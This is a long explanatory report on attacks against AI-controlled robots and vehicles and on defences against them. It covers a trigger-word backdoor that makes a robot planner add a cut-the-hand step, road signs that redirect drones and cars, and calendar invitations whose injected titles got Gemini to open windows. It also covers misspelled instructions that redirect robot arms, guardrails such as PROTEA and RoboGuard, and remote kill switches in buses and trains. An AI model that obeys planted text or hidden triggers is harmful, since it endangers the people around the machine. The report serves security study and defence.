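The researchers showed the result on a robot arm mounted on a wheeled base, using a toy knife and a toy hand. When they asked it to serve an apple and added the trigger word, the robot planned to find the apple, put it on a cutting board, find the knife, pick it up and cut the hand. Only the last step differed from a normal plan.

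Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven open models, including GPT2-Large, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1. The attack succeeded between 97.3 and 100 per cent of the time. Without the trigger, the planners avoided the harmful steps at least 99.4 per cent of the time.

The attack success rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it gives partial credit. The harmful plan had three steps (find the knife, pick it up, cut the hand), and a plan with only the first two would score 67 per cent although nobody gets hurt. Still, a score of 97.3 per cent means that at least about 92 per cent of the plans contained all three steps.

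An owner would have trouble noticing the backdoor in normal use. The researchers ran six household tasks in a simulator with five of the models, and the average success rate was slightly higher after the attack for all five. Results on individual tasks varied a lot in both directions. With Llama-2-7B, for example, success at reading a book fell from 91 to 70 per cent, while success at watching television rose from 5 to 51 per cent.

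One add-on can also hold many triggers, so an attacker doesn't have to repeat the same odd word. When the researchers used ten hand-picked triggers, the planner treated unrelated words as triggers up to 71.6 per cent of the time, which would soon have exposed the attack. With triggers chosen by an algorithm, the rate fell to 2.5 per cent.

Popular Science reports the researchers' warning about robots that depend on a compromised third-party model. The attack in the paper is harder to spot, because a robot maker could use an untouched model from a company it trusts and still be exposed through a small add-on from a contractor.

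The evidence covers only household tasks and open models with no more than about eight billion parameters. The researchers had no access to the inside of proprietary models such as those behind ChatGPT. A commercial service that accepts only text would have no place for the add-on, though a dishonest supplier might find another way to alter a model. The researchers ran a demonstration on the real robot but did not measure a success rate. Somebody still has to give the robot the trigger word, although that person needn't know what it does.

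### PROTEA: judging each step in the light of earlier ones

The same laboratory also built a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses a second language model to judge the robot's plan. This check doesn't require knowing whether a jailbreak, a backdoor or a mistake produced the plan.

Some harmful plans contain no step that looks harmful. Throwing away a cardboard box is fine unless the robot put someone's medicine in it earlier. To catch such plans, PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then shows the judge one action at a time, together with the previous actions and the current state of the relevant objects. If the judge approves the action, another call to the language model works out how it changes the room, and PROTEA moves on to the next step. Otherwise, PROTEA stops the robot.

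To test this, the researchers inserted harmful behaviour from a list of 91 examples into 750 ordinary household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method that shows the judge the whole plan at once. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

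| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three judges, the more elaborate method caught no more attacks and raised many more false alarms, because a judge that sees one step at a time tends to flag harmless steps as dangerous. For instance, the method flagged the robot for merely approaching a bin.

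PROTEA did help three weaker judges, which all caught considerably more harmful plans with it, even when the harmful steps were far apart. Without it, when they were shown the whole plan at once, Phi-4 caught 50.7 per cent of the harmful plans, Mixtral-8x22B 53.2 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B 78.7 per cent.

Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that PROTEA is "reasonably accurate." That is a fair description of how well it catches harmful plans, but with Grok-3-mini nearly a third of its alarms were false. The share would be higher in a real home, where almost every plan is harmless. An owner who gets false alarms every day may well switch the judge off.

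PROTEA also needs a judge that the attacker hasn't altered, so a buyer worried about backdoors shouldn't get the planner and the judge from the same supplier. The published tests don't include plans from a planner infected with MuTRAP. The judge should easily catch a plan that ends with cutting a hand, but a real attacker could choose a less obvious harm.

### RoboGuard: rules grounded in the scene

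RoboGuard comes from several of the people behind RoboPAIR. Its designers start with general rules, such as not harming anyone and keeping out of dangerous areas. A trusted language model reads these rules together with the robot's current map and turns them into precise restrictions, for example that the robot must not enter the area where a person is standing. This model never sees the user's order, so the user can't talk it round. An ordinary program then checks whether the plan satisfies every restriction at once:

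φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

where each φᵢ is one restriction and ∧ means "and". If the plan breaks any of them, RoboGuard replaces it with a safe one.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with a GPT-4o planner on the harmful tasks from the Jackal experiment. In simulation, RoboPAIR succeeded in 92.3 per cent of attempts without RoboGuard and in 2.3 per cent with it. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it succeeded in 5.2 per cent of attempts. On a real Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. The robot still completed all ten harmless tasks with RoboGuard on.

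In one real-world trial, the researchers told the robot to find and hit a person. The robot's map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard let it explore. When the robot detected somebody, RoboGuard added a restriction and stopped the robot from driving to that person. A filter that checked only the order would have had to allow or block it before the robot detected anyone.

RoboGuard's plans provably always satisfy φ, but this guarantee protects only against the dangers that φ covers. If the trusted model misses a danger, the program enforces an incomplete list. Some failures came from objects with two uses, such as a hammer that could also be a weapon. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, so an attacker who can mislead the robot's sensors could undermine it.

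Independent tests were much less favourable. In the simulated home, Wang and colleagues found that harm still occurred in 23.9 per cent of cases with RoboGuard, about half the rate without it. They also report that RoboGuard failed to intervene in 82 per cent of cases. That is hard to reconcile with the fall in harm, because intervening in the other 18 per cent could have lowered the rate by at most 18 percentage points, and it fell by 24. The count may leave out plans that RoboGuard quietly corrected, so the harm rate is the better measure of its effect.

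The tasks probably explain much of the difference from the original results. RoboGuard's designers tested it mainly on a robot that drives around and inspects things, where a restriction can often be a place to avoid. A household robot can start a fire with a stove and a piece of paper, so the trusted model's restrictions have to cover that combination. In the tests in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard traced back to an error in the restrictions, which supports this explanation. RoboGuard also did badly on orders that mixed a safe task with a dangerous one, because it accepted or rejected the whole order.

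A stricter guardrail can prevent more harm. Wang and colleagues found that RoboSafe, which inspects every movement just before the robot makes it, cut harm to 5.8 per cent. But it also blocked 91 per cent of safe orders, which would leave the robot of little use. Giving a guardrail more information didn't always help. When the researchers added the camera image to Llama Guard, a filter that had been checking the text of each plan, harm rose from 21.2 to 34.1 per cent. They suspect that the filter judged plans to be safe because the kitchen in the image looked ordinary.

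Robot makers can avoid some of this difficulty by giving the model fewer functions to call. The Go2's model could call a function that switched off obstacle avoidance, and Robey and colleagues got the model to use it, after which the robot would walk into whatever was in front of it. A voice assistant doesn't need that function, and leaving it out would have prevented this attack without a guardrail.

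## Text and images that redirect a machine's AI: road signs, calendar invitations and altered prompts

An attacker may be able to redirect a machine by leaving text where its AI model will read it during normal operation, such as on a roadside sign or in the owner's calendar. The attacker does not need to give the machine orders, as in a jailbreak, or to have reached its model before delivery, as in a backdoor. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used such text to divert simulated drones, a small robotic car and robot arms, and to open the windows of a flat through Google's assistant.

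### One channel for orders and observations

A vision-language model takes in words and pictures separately but processes them together. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the usual structure, slightly simplified here, as

y = L(V(I), T(p))

where I is the camera image and p the written instructions. V converts the image into lists of numbers, T does the same for the text, and the language model L produces the answer y from both. Engineers design V so that its output fits in among the words from T. A photographed sign and a typed order therefore reach L in the same form. The model can often work out which words came from the picture, but nothing forces it to treat them differently.

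Ordinary software can reliably prevent this kind of confusion. For example, passing the Wi-Fi password strictly as data would have stopped UniPwn's hidden commands from running. A language model has no equivalent setting, because every part of its input can influence its output. Training can make it less likely to obey text from the wrong source, but doesn't rule it out. Telling the model to ignore all text in the scene isn't a good solution either, because a car has to respond to stop signs and detours.

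Whether a model follows written instructions seems to depend largely on their content. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave four models a name and showed them pictures containing written instructions. The models were more likely to follow instructions that matched the name, although anyone could have written them.

### CHAI: signs for drones and cars

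Burbano and colleagues assumed an attacker who can put up a sign but can't touch the machine or its software. The attacker knows the machine's task and the standing instructions of its model, and can test ideas on the same model beforehand. The attacker doesn't know exactly which picture the camera will take, so one sign has to work from many viewpoints. The researchers therefore looked for the sign s that maximises

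Σᵢ 1[f(p, Iᵢ + s) = y*]

where Iᵢ + s is the i-th test image with the sign added, f is the model and y* is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket counts 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 when it doesn't.

The search had two stages. First, a language model proposed short phrases and received feedback on which ones worked. An optimisation program then tried combinations of phrases and colours, concentrating on the kinds that had done best so far.

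The researchers tested the signs on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing, and the sign was on the crowded roof. The second used DriveLM, a driving agent that answers questions about street photographs before it chooses an action. The researchers digitally added the signs to real photographs. In the third, a drone system called CloudTrack had to find a police car, and the attacker put a police department's name on an ordinary car.

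The table shows how often two models gave the attacker's answer on images that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The columns without a sign show how often each model gave the attacker's answer when there was no attack. InternVL, a small open model, did so in a third of the driving scenes, so the sign added only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5 per cent on CloudTrack, but the highest figure in its result tables is 92.5 per cent.

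The wording of a sign affected success more than its appearance, though both contributed. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a badly chosen phrase in the best colours succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25.5 per cent for well-chosen phrases in plain colours and 72.8 per cent for the full method. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, and passers-by might not understand them.

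Readable text is a much more practical way to attack these models than the older method of adding a meaningless pattern to the image to confuse them. Burbano and colleagues tested the older method on another open model in the landing task. A pattern covering 5.5 per cent of the image succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, and one covering 64 per cent succeeded 40 per cent of the time.

The researchers also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the view changed continuously as the drone moved. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but adding a sign made it land on a roof strewn with debris in 92 per cent of runs.

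### A printed sign in front of a real robot

The only real machine in the CHAI experiments was a small robotic car with a front camera. The researchers parked a second robotic car in its way, so the right command was to stop. They then printed signs telling the first car to proceed, and placed them on or beside the parked car.

GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in 4.3 per cent of cases without a sign, 87.8 per cent with the sign on the parked car, and 92.5 per cent with the sign beside it. The figures for InternVL were 17.4, 54.3 and 42.1 per cent. The researchers varied the lighting and the positions of the car and the sign. Their description of the evaluation refers to photographs taken by the robot, so these figures seem to count wrong commands rather than collisions.

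GPT-4o's written explanation correctly described the risk that the car might hit something if it moved forward, but gave more weight to the sign, which it took as a suggestion that moving was safe.

In one of the driving scenes covered in Schneier's blog post *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (2026), a sign got the model to turn left while pedestrians were crossing there. Few human drivers would do that, whatever the sign said. A reader of the post wanted to see the same tests on human drivers, which is reasonable because a convincing false detour sign would fool most people.

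Ling and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which the attacker doesn't know what the user has asked the model to do and can't experiment on the target system. They chose the wording in advance and looked for places in the scene where a model was likely to attend to it. Across ten models, they report success rates of 70 to 98 per cent in simulated environments. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, the rate stayed above 80 per cent when they changed the distance, the rotation of the text and the lighting, and when motion blurred the image. Because the two groups' results agree, CHAI's result is unlikely to have depended on one model or one phrase.

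### Calendar invitations that opened a window

An attacker doesn't need to be near the machine if its model reads the owner's messages. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked assistants that people were already using, built on Google's Gemini models. These assistants could read email and calendars, open phone apps and operate smart-home devices.

The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, Gemini fetched the event titles, including the attacker's, and the instructions became part of the conversation. When the victim later thanked Gemini, it opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the invitation.

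Google had tried to prevent one part of the assistant from misusing another. A central model, the orchestrator, planned the work and called specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's working notes stayed private. But the calendar agent had to report the event titles to the orchestrator, and its report included the attacker's instructions. The orchestrator then called the home agent itself, which the design allowed.

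The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, most of them digital, such as deleting appointments or streaming video of the victim. They used only their own accounts and homes. They filmed every attack but don't report how often each one worked. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of such attacks, notes that a question about the calendar may not trigger the hidden instructions. The unwanted invitation also has to appear in the calendar, which depends on the owner's settings.

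Nassi and colleagues rated ten of the 14 threats as high risk or worse, using a method they adapted from a car security standard. They scored the likelihood of an attack from 0 to 3 on six factors: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the victim has to do. On their definitions, a typical attack gets

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

which counts as "very likely". This is really a measure of how easy the attack is to attempt. None of the six factors covers how often the attack works or how many people would want to carry it out. A burglar who can open a window remotely still has to know which flat it belongs to and come to the building.

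### Google's response

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and release protections. In a statement it asked them to include in the paper, Google said it had made the fixes a high priority. It had introduced more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google said these protections had reached all users before the researchers published in August.

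The statement also called the techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with videos of Google's own products opening a window. Google's response otherwise compares well with those in the other cases. Like Subaru, Google could fix the problem on its own servers.

Asking the owner for confirmation is probably the most dependable of the three protections. A classifier has to recognise the attacker's text, which can take many forms, whereas a confirmation request works even if the text has fully redirected the model. But the owner has to read the request, and people who see too many tend to approve them without thinking. Confirmation is also much less suitable for a moving car than for a boiler.

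Nassi and colleagues estimated that a good set of defences would lower the likelihood score to

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

which counts as "unlikely", though only just, because the next category starts at 1.2. They reached this figure by judging how hard a list of five recommended defences would be to defeat. They did not repeat the attacks against the protections that Google had actually installed.

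The researchers hoped their paper would do for language models what the Jeep attack had done for cars. Both teams showed a physical effect on a product people already owned. But the Jeep's open port was a mistake, and a patch could close it completely. Google can only limit what a calendar title triggers, because the assistant still has to read the title.

### A misspelling that changes the robot's goal

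A vision-language-action model uses its written instruction differently from a planner that reads an order once and makes a plan. It consults the instruction again every time it chooses the next movement. In simplified form,

aₖ = M(q, oₖ)

sₖ₊₁ = F(sₖ, aₖ)

where q is the instruction, oₖ is what the robot's cameras show at step k, M is the model and aₖ is the movement it chooses. F describes how that movement changes the state of the world from sₖ to sₖ₊₁, which determines what the cameras show next. A flaw in q therefore affects every step, and each wrong movement changes the view on which the next one depends.

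Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues exploited this in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (June 2026). They asked whether a tiny change to an instruction could make the robot complete a different task chosen by the attacker. In their main example, the operator tells the robot to put a bowl on the stove, but the attacker wants it on a plate. The altered instruction still had to read as an order about the stove, and it couldn't mention the plate or tell the robot to disregard anything.

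To find such instructions, the researchers tried candidates on the robot and compared its movements with those it made when they openly asked for the plate. They kept the candidates that produced the closest movements and tried variations of them. They counted an attack as successful only if the bowl ended up on the plate and the original task failed.

They support the method with a bound on the final error:

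δ_K ≤ c × Σₖ α^(K−1−k) × εₖ

Here εₖ is the difference at step k between the robot's movement and one that leads to the attacker's goal, K is the number of steps, and c and α describe how strongly differences carry forward. If all the εₖ are small, the final distance δ_K from the attacker's intended result is small. When α is above 1, early differences affect that distance most, so a small difference in how the robot first reaches can determine the outcome.

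In LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the attack succeeded between 82.8 and 97.5 per cent of the time on nine models, and more than 90 per cent on seven of them. The successful instructions differed from the originals by an average of 3.4 characters.

The researchers also traced the cause inside one model, π0.5, which splits text into fragments. A misspelled destination breaks into unfamiliar fragments. When the researchers replaced the internal signals for those fragments with the signals for the correct spelling, the robot's first movements no longer headed for the attacker's target. Doing the same for words such as "put" and "bowl" had little effect.

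Three features of the test favour the attacker. The success rates cover only cases in which the robot could do both the original task and the attacker's task when asked plainly. OpenVLA, one of the models, could do the attacker's task in 69.4 per cent of cases, so the attack's 91.8 per cent success rate against it corresponds to at most about 64 per cent of all cases. The attacker could also try many wordings. In simulation, the final test used the same scene as the search for those wordings, so an instruction that worked with the bowl in one place may fail with the bowl in another.

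Tests on real hardware partly answer that last point. The researchers trained three of the model families on a small tabletop arm, the SO-100, and ran 15 trials of each of 20 tasks under each kind of instruction. They moved the objects by up to about three centimetres between trials. They report that altered instructions also redirected the real arm and that its success at the original tasks collapsed. They searched for these instructions on the arm itself, with a person putting the objects back after each attempt, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could prepare the instructions in simulation and then use them on a robot elsewhere.

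*SABER* (March 2026) also attacks vision-language-action models by changing only the instruction. It trains a language model to make the edits, and this model matched or outperformed GPT-5 mini with fewer edits. But its changes were much larger than those in the redirection study. For one type of attack, they averaged 114 to 130 characters per attempt, which a person reading the instruction would surely notice. All the tests were in simulation.

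### Who would alter an instruction?

The redirection study assumes an attacker who can change the operator's instruction before it reaches the robot, for example through a hijacked app or a shared task list. Such an attacker could usually just replace "stove" with "plate". The subtle version is useful only if a person or a filter checks the text first, or if someone investigates later, since the change could pass for a typing error.

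The attack therefore matters less for a robot whose app nobody supervises, because cruder methods work there, and more for a factory that relies on reviewing instructions. The study also found a defence that such a factory could adopt fairly easily. The researchers cleaned up instructions in several ways before passing them to π0.5, and let the attacker adapt to each method.

| Treatment of the instruction | Attack success rate | Normal performance retained |
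|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 100% |
| Standardise unusual characters | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| Remove extra spaces | 83.7% | 99.4% |
| Remove punctuation | 58.3% | 98.6% |
| Correct spelling | 31.8% | 96.9% |
| Substitute the nearest command from a fixed list | 7.4% | 94.2% |

The fixed list works best because the attacker's exact wording never reaches the model. But it also removes much of the reason for using a language model, which is that people can ask for things nobody put on a list. An order to place a mug next to a plate could turn into an order to place it on the plate. This limitation is probably acceptable for a factory arm with 20 jobs, but it would make a household robot much less useful.

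### From research robots to machines in use

These experiments show that text can redirect a model, but not how often it could redirect a machine that people use. Most of the robot results come from simulators or stored images. The hardware tests involved a small robotic car, a ground vehicle and a tabletop arm, all under the researchers' control. The calendar attacks did work on a commercial product, but they have no measured success rate.

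A street sign also has to be legible to a vehicle's camera, which may see it from the side, at a distance or in poor light, and for only a second or two. CHAI's signs still worked when the researchers added artificial rain to the images, and Ling and colleagues tested several of these conditions on a real vehicle. Neither group tested a full-sized car at road speed.

Sign text may have less influence on commercial driverless cars. A sign can change what a car does in DriveLM because a vision-language model chooses the car's action. Ling and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the need to react in real time limits the use of such models in safety-critical control, and that they mostly help to interpret the scene. If a separate system brakes for pedestrians regardless of what the model recommends, a false sign might send the car down the wrong street but shouldn't make it hit anyone. Outsiders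 generally can't inspect how a particular company divides these jobs, so success rates from research agents shouldn't be applied to robotaxis.

Newer models could be more or less vulnerable than the ones tested. CHAI used GPT-4o, and the calendar study used versions of Gemini that Google has since replaced. Newer models may be better trained to resist injected instructions, but they also tend to read text more accurately. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead than InternVL because it was better at reading the signs, so improvements in vision alone could make the problem worse.

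The researchers also doubt the two simplest defences. A household robot could accept instructions only from people it recognises, but a car on a public street can't know in advance which road worker will hold up a sign. Blocking all text would leave the car unable to respond to that worker, and the researchers point to videos of driverless cars already struggling with people who direct traffic. They propose filters, further training and mathematically guaranteed protection, but tested none of them.

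A designer could partly protect a machine by letting text in the scene make it more cautious but never less. A sign could then stop a car but not send it forward against the evidence of its other sensors, and a notice on a roof could not make a machine treat the roof as safe. An attacker could still stop traffic with a false stop sign, as a prankster can today, but that usually does less harm than a collision.

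### Where researchers have looked

Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences for robots and vehicles that use large AI models, up to 15 August 2026. Attack research mostly examines the machine's perception of its surroundings and the interface through which the model commands actions. Defence research concentrates on checking actions before or while the machine carries them out.

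Researchers have paid much less attention to stored context and long-term memory, to the networks and middleware that connect a robot's parts, and to messages between robots. Memory deserves more work because, as Nassi and colleagues warn in the calendar study, an injected instruction can also be saved in an assistant's stored information and influence later conversations. A false sign, by contrast, affects only the machines that pass it. Messages between robots could spread a false instruction from one machine to a whole team.

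Liu and colleagues warn that paper counts measure research attention, and that a heavily studied weakness isn't necessarily more dangerous in practice. Their survey also deliberately centres on AI models, so only five of the 58 attack records belong to the category for surrounding systems such as networks and supply chains. The counts are therefore little help in judging flaws such as the missing server checks that exposed the Shark and DJI vacuums.

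## Yutong buses in Norway and other machines their makers can switch off

A maker that can update a bus or a tractor remotely may also be able to stop it. The maker's commands are genuine, so it doesn't need to exploit a missing server check like Kia's or fool the machine with a misleading road sign. A dealer sometimes has the same power. In 2025 a Norwegian transport company examined how much control the maker had over a Chinese-made bus that was working normally. In other countries, farm machines, trains, solar equipment and cars did stop, though it is often unclear who or what stopped them.

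### Two buses inside a mountain

Ruter runs public transport in Oslo and the neighbouring region of Akershus, and has more than 100 buses from the Chinese maker Yutong. In the summer of 2025 it took a new Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL into a disused mine. The rock blocked all radio signals, so the testers could study the buses' communications without outside interference. Two experts, Tor Indstøy of the telecoms group Telenor and Arild Tjomsland of the University of South-Eastern Norway, supported the test, according to Bus-News' *Norway Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses*.

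Ruter tested a VDL bus and a Yutong bus to find out whether anyone could use the cameras for surveillance and whether the supplier could use its digital access to interfere with the bus. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the VDL was of little interest because it could not receive over-the-air updates. The Yutong could receive them, and it had a Romanian SIM card through which the maker could reach the system that controls the battery and power supply over the mobile network. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, "in theory", stop the bus or make it unusable.

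Ruter found a connection from the maker to equipment the bus needs to run. It doesn't report that anyone used the connection to send a stop command, or that the bus's software already contained such a command. A maker that can replace the software could presumably add one later.

The two buses differed in age as well as maker, so we can't learn much about Chinese and European makers in general by comparing them. A new European bus may well accept remote updates too. The Romanian SIM card drew a lot of press attention, but a SIM card's country doesn't show where a command would come from.

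### What the test did not find

The cameras were not connected to the internet, so they couldn't transmit pictures. Nobody could drive the bus remotely, according to *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Møller adds in *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* that the testers found no evidence that Yutong had misused its access.

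Ruter also found that few of the bus's systems were linked to each other and that only one route connected its critical functions to the outside, which makes the bus fairly easy to isolate. Ruter compares the bus's functions to those of a car from 2016 and expects later buses, with more driver assistance, to be harder to protect.

Experts found ordinary security flaws in a Chinese update platform that serves Yutong and other customers. The provider fixed them after receiving a report. Ruter doesn't explain what an intruder could have done with the flaws.

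### Yutong's reply

*Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (Lim, 2026) reports that Yutong called Ruter's findings "technically impossible". Yutong said its update system had no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking. It said it sent updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affected only comfort, the display and diagnostics. Yutong stores encrypted data from its European vehicles in Frankfurt and says it uses the data only for maintenance and improvement.

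Some of Yutong's account is compatible with Ruter's. A modem with no link to the motor or the brakes could still stop a bus by cutting its power. But battery and power control is not a comfort function, so Yutong's description of its updates conflicts with what Ruter found. Ruter's public summary leaves out the technical evidence, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which account is right. According to OKdiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*, Yutong saw the report before publication, and Ruter said the company's comments had not changed the main findings.

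Ruter's account is more convincing than Yutong's because it is limited to one bus that experts examined directly. Yutong's point about approval also doesn't address the concern, since a maker that always asks for approval may still be technically able to act without it.

### What it costs to remove the SIM card

The Norwegian investigators concluded that removing the SIM card would prevent remote deactivation but would also disable other connected services, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*.

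Some Finnish bus companies have already disconnected their Yutongs, following guidance from the importer. Johanna Wallin, transport director at HSL, the Helsinki region's transport authority, told MTV Uutiset in *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* that disconnected buses lose remote fault diagnosis and that repairs under warranty may be affected. These drawbacks are considerable for HSL, where about half the buses are electric and about half of those are Yutongs. A disconnected bus also has to visit a workshop for security fixes, which can be slow, as the Jeep recall showed.

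It is also unclear whether removing the card works. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) point out in *ITS Norway mener* that nobody demonstrated this in Ruter's test, and that the testers only suggested isolating the communication module that contains the card. Tjomsland took part in the test, so his correction carries more weight than the press reports. He and Breivik add that a vehicle may have Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite links, and that a tiny built-in SIM could be hidden among its electronics. They are writing about connected vehicles in general, whereas Ruter found only one route into the Yutong it tested. Further tests were due in autumn 2026.

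### How Norway responded

Norway has quickly come to depend on Chinese buses. According to ministry figures in Bussmagasinet's *Norge* (2026), the share of new buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation, in practice China, rose from zero in 2018 to 41 per cent in 2024 and 65 per cent in 2025.

In August 2026 the transport ministry proposed two measures in *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (Samferdselsdepartementet, 2026). The first is guidance that would advise counties to get a substantial share of their buses from countries that Norway cooperates with on security, and to spread their purchases among makers. The second would let counties depart from the zero-emission requirement for city buses when security requires it. The ministry expects counties to look first for electric buses from the cooperating countries,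 and to consider other fuels only if that is technically impossible or much more expensive.

The ministry says the weakness lies in modern buses generally, not in electric motors, and that a Chinese diesel bus would be no safer than a Chinese electric one. News reports sometimes presented the choice as one between Chinese electric buses and safe diesel ones. The ministry also thinks Chinese actors are unlikely to carry out a direct cyberattack on Chinese vehicle brands. It is mainly concerned about what could happen in a worse political situation, when Norway might need buses to evacuate civilians or move troops. It expects that, without new measures, buses from countries outside Norway's security cooperation will make up about 60 per cent of the total by 2033.

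The consultation runs until 19 November 2026, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). *Krever strengere regler for kinesiske busser* (Solberg, 2026) reports that Sylvi Listhaug, leader of the opposition Progress Party, wants binding rules instead of guidance. Ruter has postponed its own zero-emission target by three years. It blamed poor roads, but *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa* (Viseth, 2026) notes that the delay may give Ruter more time to choose European buses.

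The ministry admits that it doesn't yet know enough to judge technical protections. In May 2026 it ordered the roads administration to study them, with results due by 1 February 2027 (Samferdselsdepartementet, *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18*, 2026). The study must consider whether buses can run for long periods without a network connection. This is probably the most important question, because an operator can only refuse the maker's access if the bus keeps working without it.

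### Denmark and Britain

Movia, the transport company for Copenhagen and the surrounding region, was even more exposed than Ruter. Københavns Kommune's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025) counts 420 Chinese-made buses among the 613 electric buses in Movia's daily service, 262 of them Yutongs. The Danish civil protection agency told Movia in September 2025 that it knew of no case of an electric bus being switched off remotely. It still advised Movia to consider whether a single compromised component used in many buses could allow an attack on the whole fleet.

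Movia commissioned a risk assessment from the audit firm EY. Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026) reports that EY found no reason to consider Chinese buses generally less secure than others, though some makers handled cyber security more maturely than others. EY described the risks as real but manageable, and linked them to remote access, software updates and driver assistance. *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reported in late September that Movia would tighten its security.

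EY's conclusion doesn't address the Norwegian government's concern, because a bus can be very well protected against outsiders and still accept commands from its maker. Norway's security authority thinks misuse is easier to arrange when almost the whole supply chain is in a country outside Norway's security cooperation.

British officials have been less consistent. Lim writes that an inquiry concluded on 3 January 2026 that remote disabling was technically possible, but found no evidence that it had happened. Five days later the transport minister Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that his department was "still looking at this" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises a letter that the Transport Secretary sent to a parliamentary committee in May. The letter said that England had about 600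 Yutongs, some 2 per cent of its buses, and that they got their updates in workshops rather than remotely. Installing updates in workshops is a useful rule, but it doesn't show that the buses have no remote connection.

Changing supplier is expensive. Movia's note estimates that European buses would raise its operators' costs by 2.2 to 4.5 per cent. Based on 2024 costs of 3.4 billion Danish kroner, that is roughly 75 to 153 million kroner a year. European makers had also delivered late. In Oslo, the bus company Unibuss replaced planned buses from the Chinese maker CRRC with Polish ones. The supplier is now claiming up to 585 million Norwegian kroner in compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Leverandør krever halv milliard av Unibuss etter omstridt bussbytte*. Unibuss disputes the claim.

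### Machines that did stop

The clearest account of machines being deliberately disabled from a distance comes from the war in Ukraine. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol. Some were taken more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the combine harvesters had been locked remotely. CNN relied heavily on a source it did not name for safety reasons, and it did not say exactly who had sent the lock command. The source said the thieves were looking for a way around the lock, so it may not have been permanent.

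In Poland, the dispute is over who put locks in the software of trains made by Newag. In 2022 several of the trains failed to start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. SPS hired members of the hacking group Dragon Sector, who extracted the trains' software. At a congress in Hamburg in December 2023, they said it contained the coordinates of competitors' workshops and could disable a train that stayed at one of them too long. They also described locks triggered by a replaced part or a particular date. Money.bg's *Yutong, които продават автобуси и в България, могат да блокират дистанционно возилата* notes that Newag had won the contract to supply the trains but not the one to maintain them.

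Newag denies building any such lock, has suggested that others tampered with the software, and has sued the hackers and the workshop. The hackers say that they didn't alter the software and that they found similar code on other operators' trains. If they did find it there, that is considerable evidence against tampering in one workshop. The locks didn't need a remote command, because the condition for stopping was already in the train's software, so removing a SIM card would not have helped the railway.

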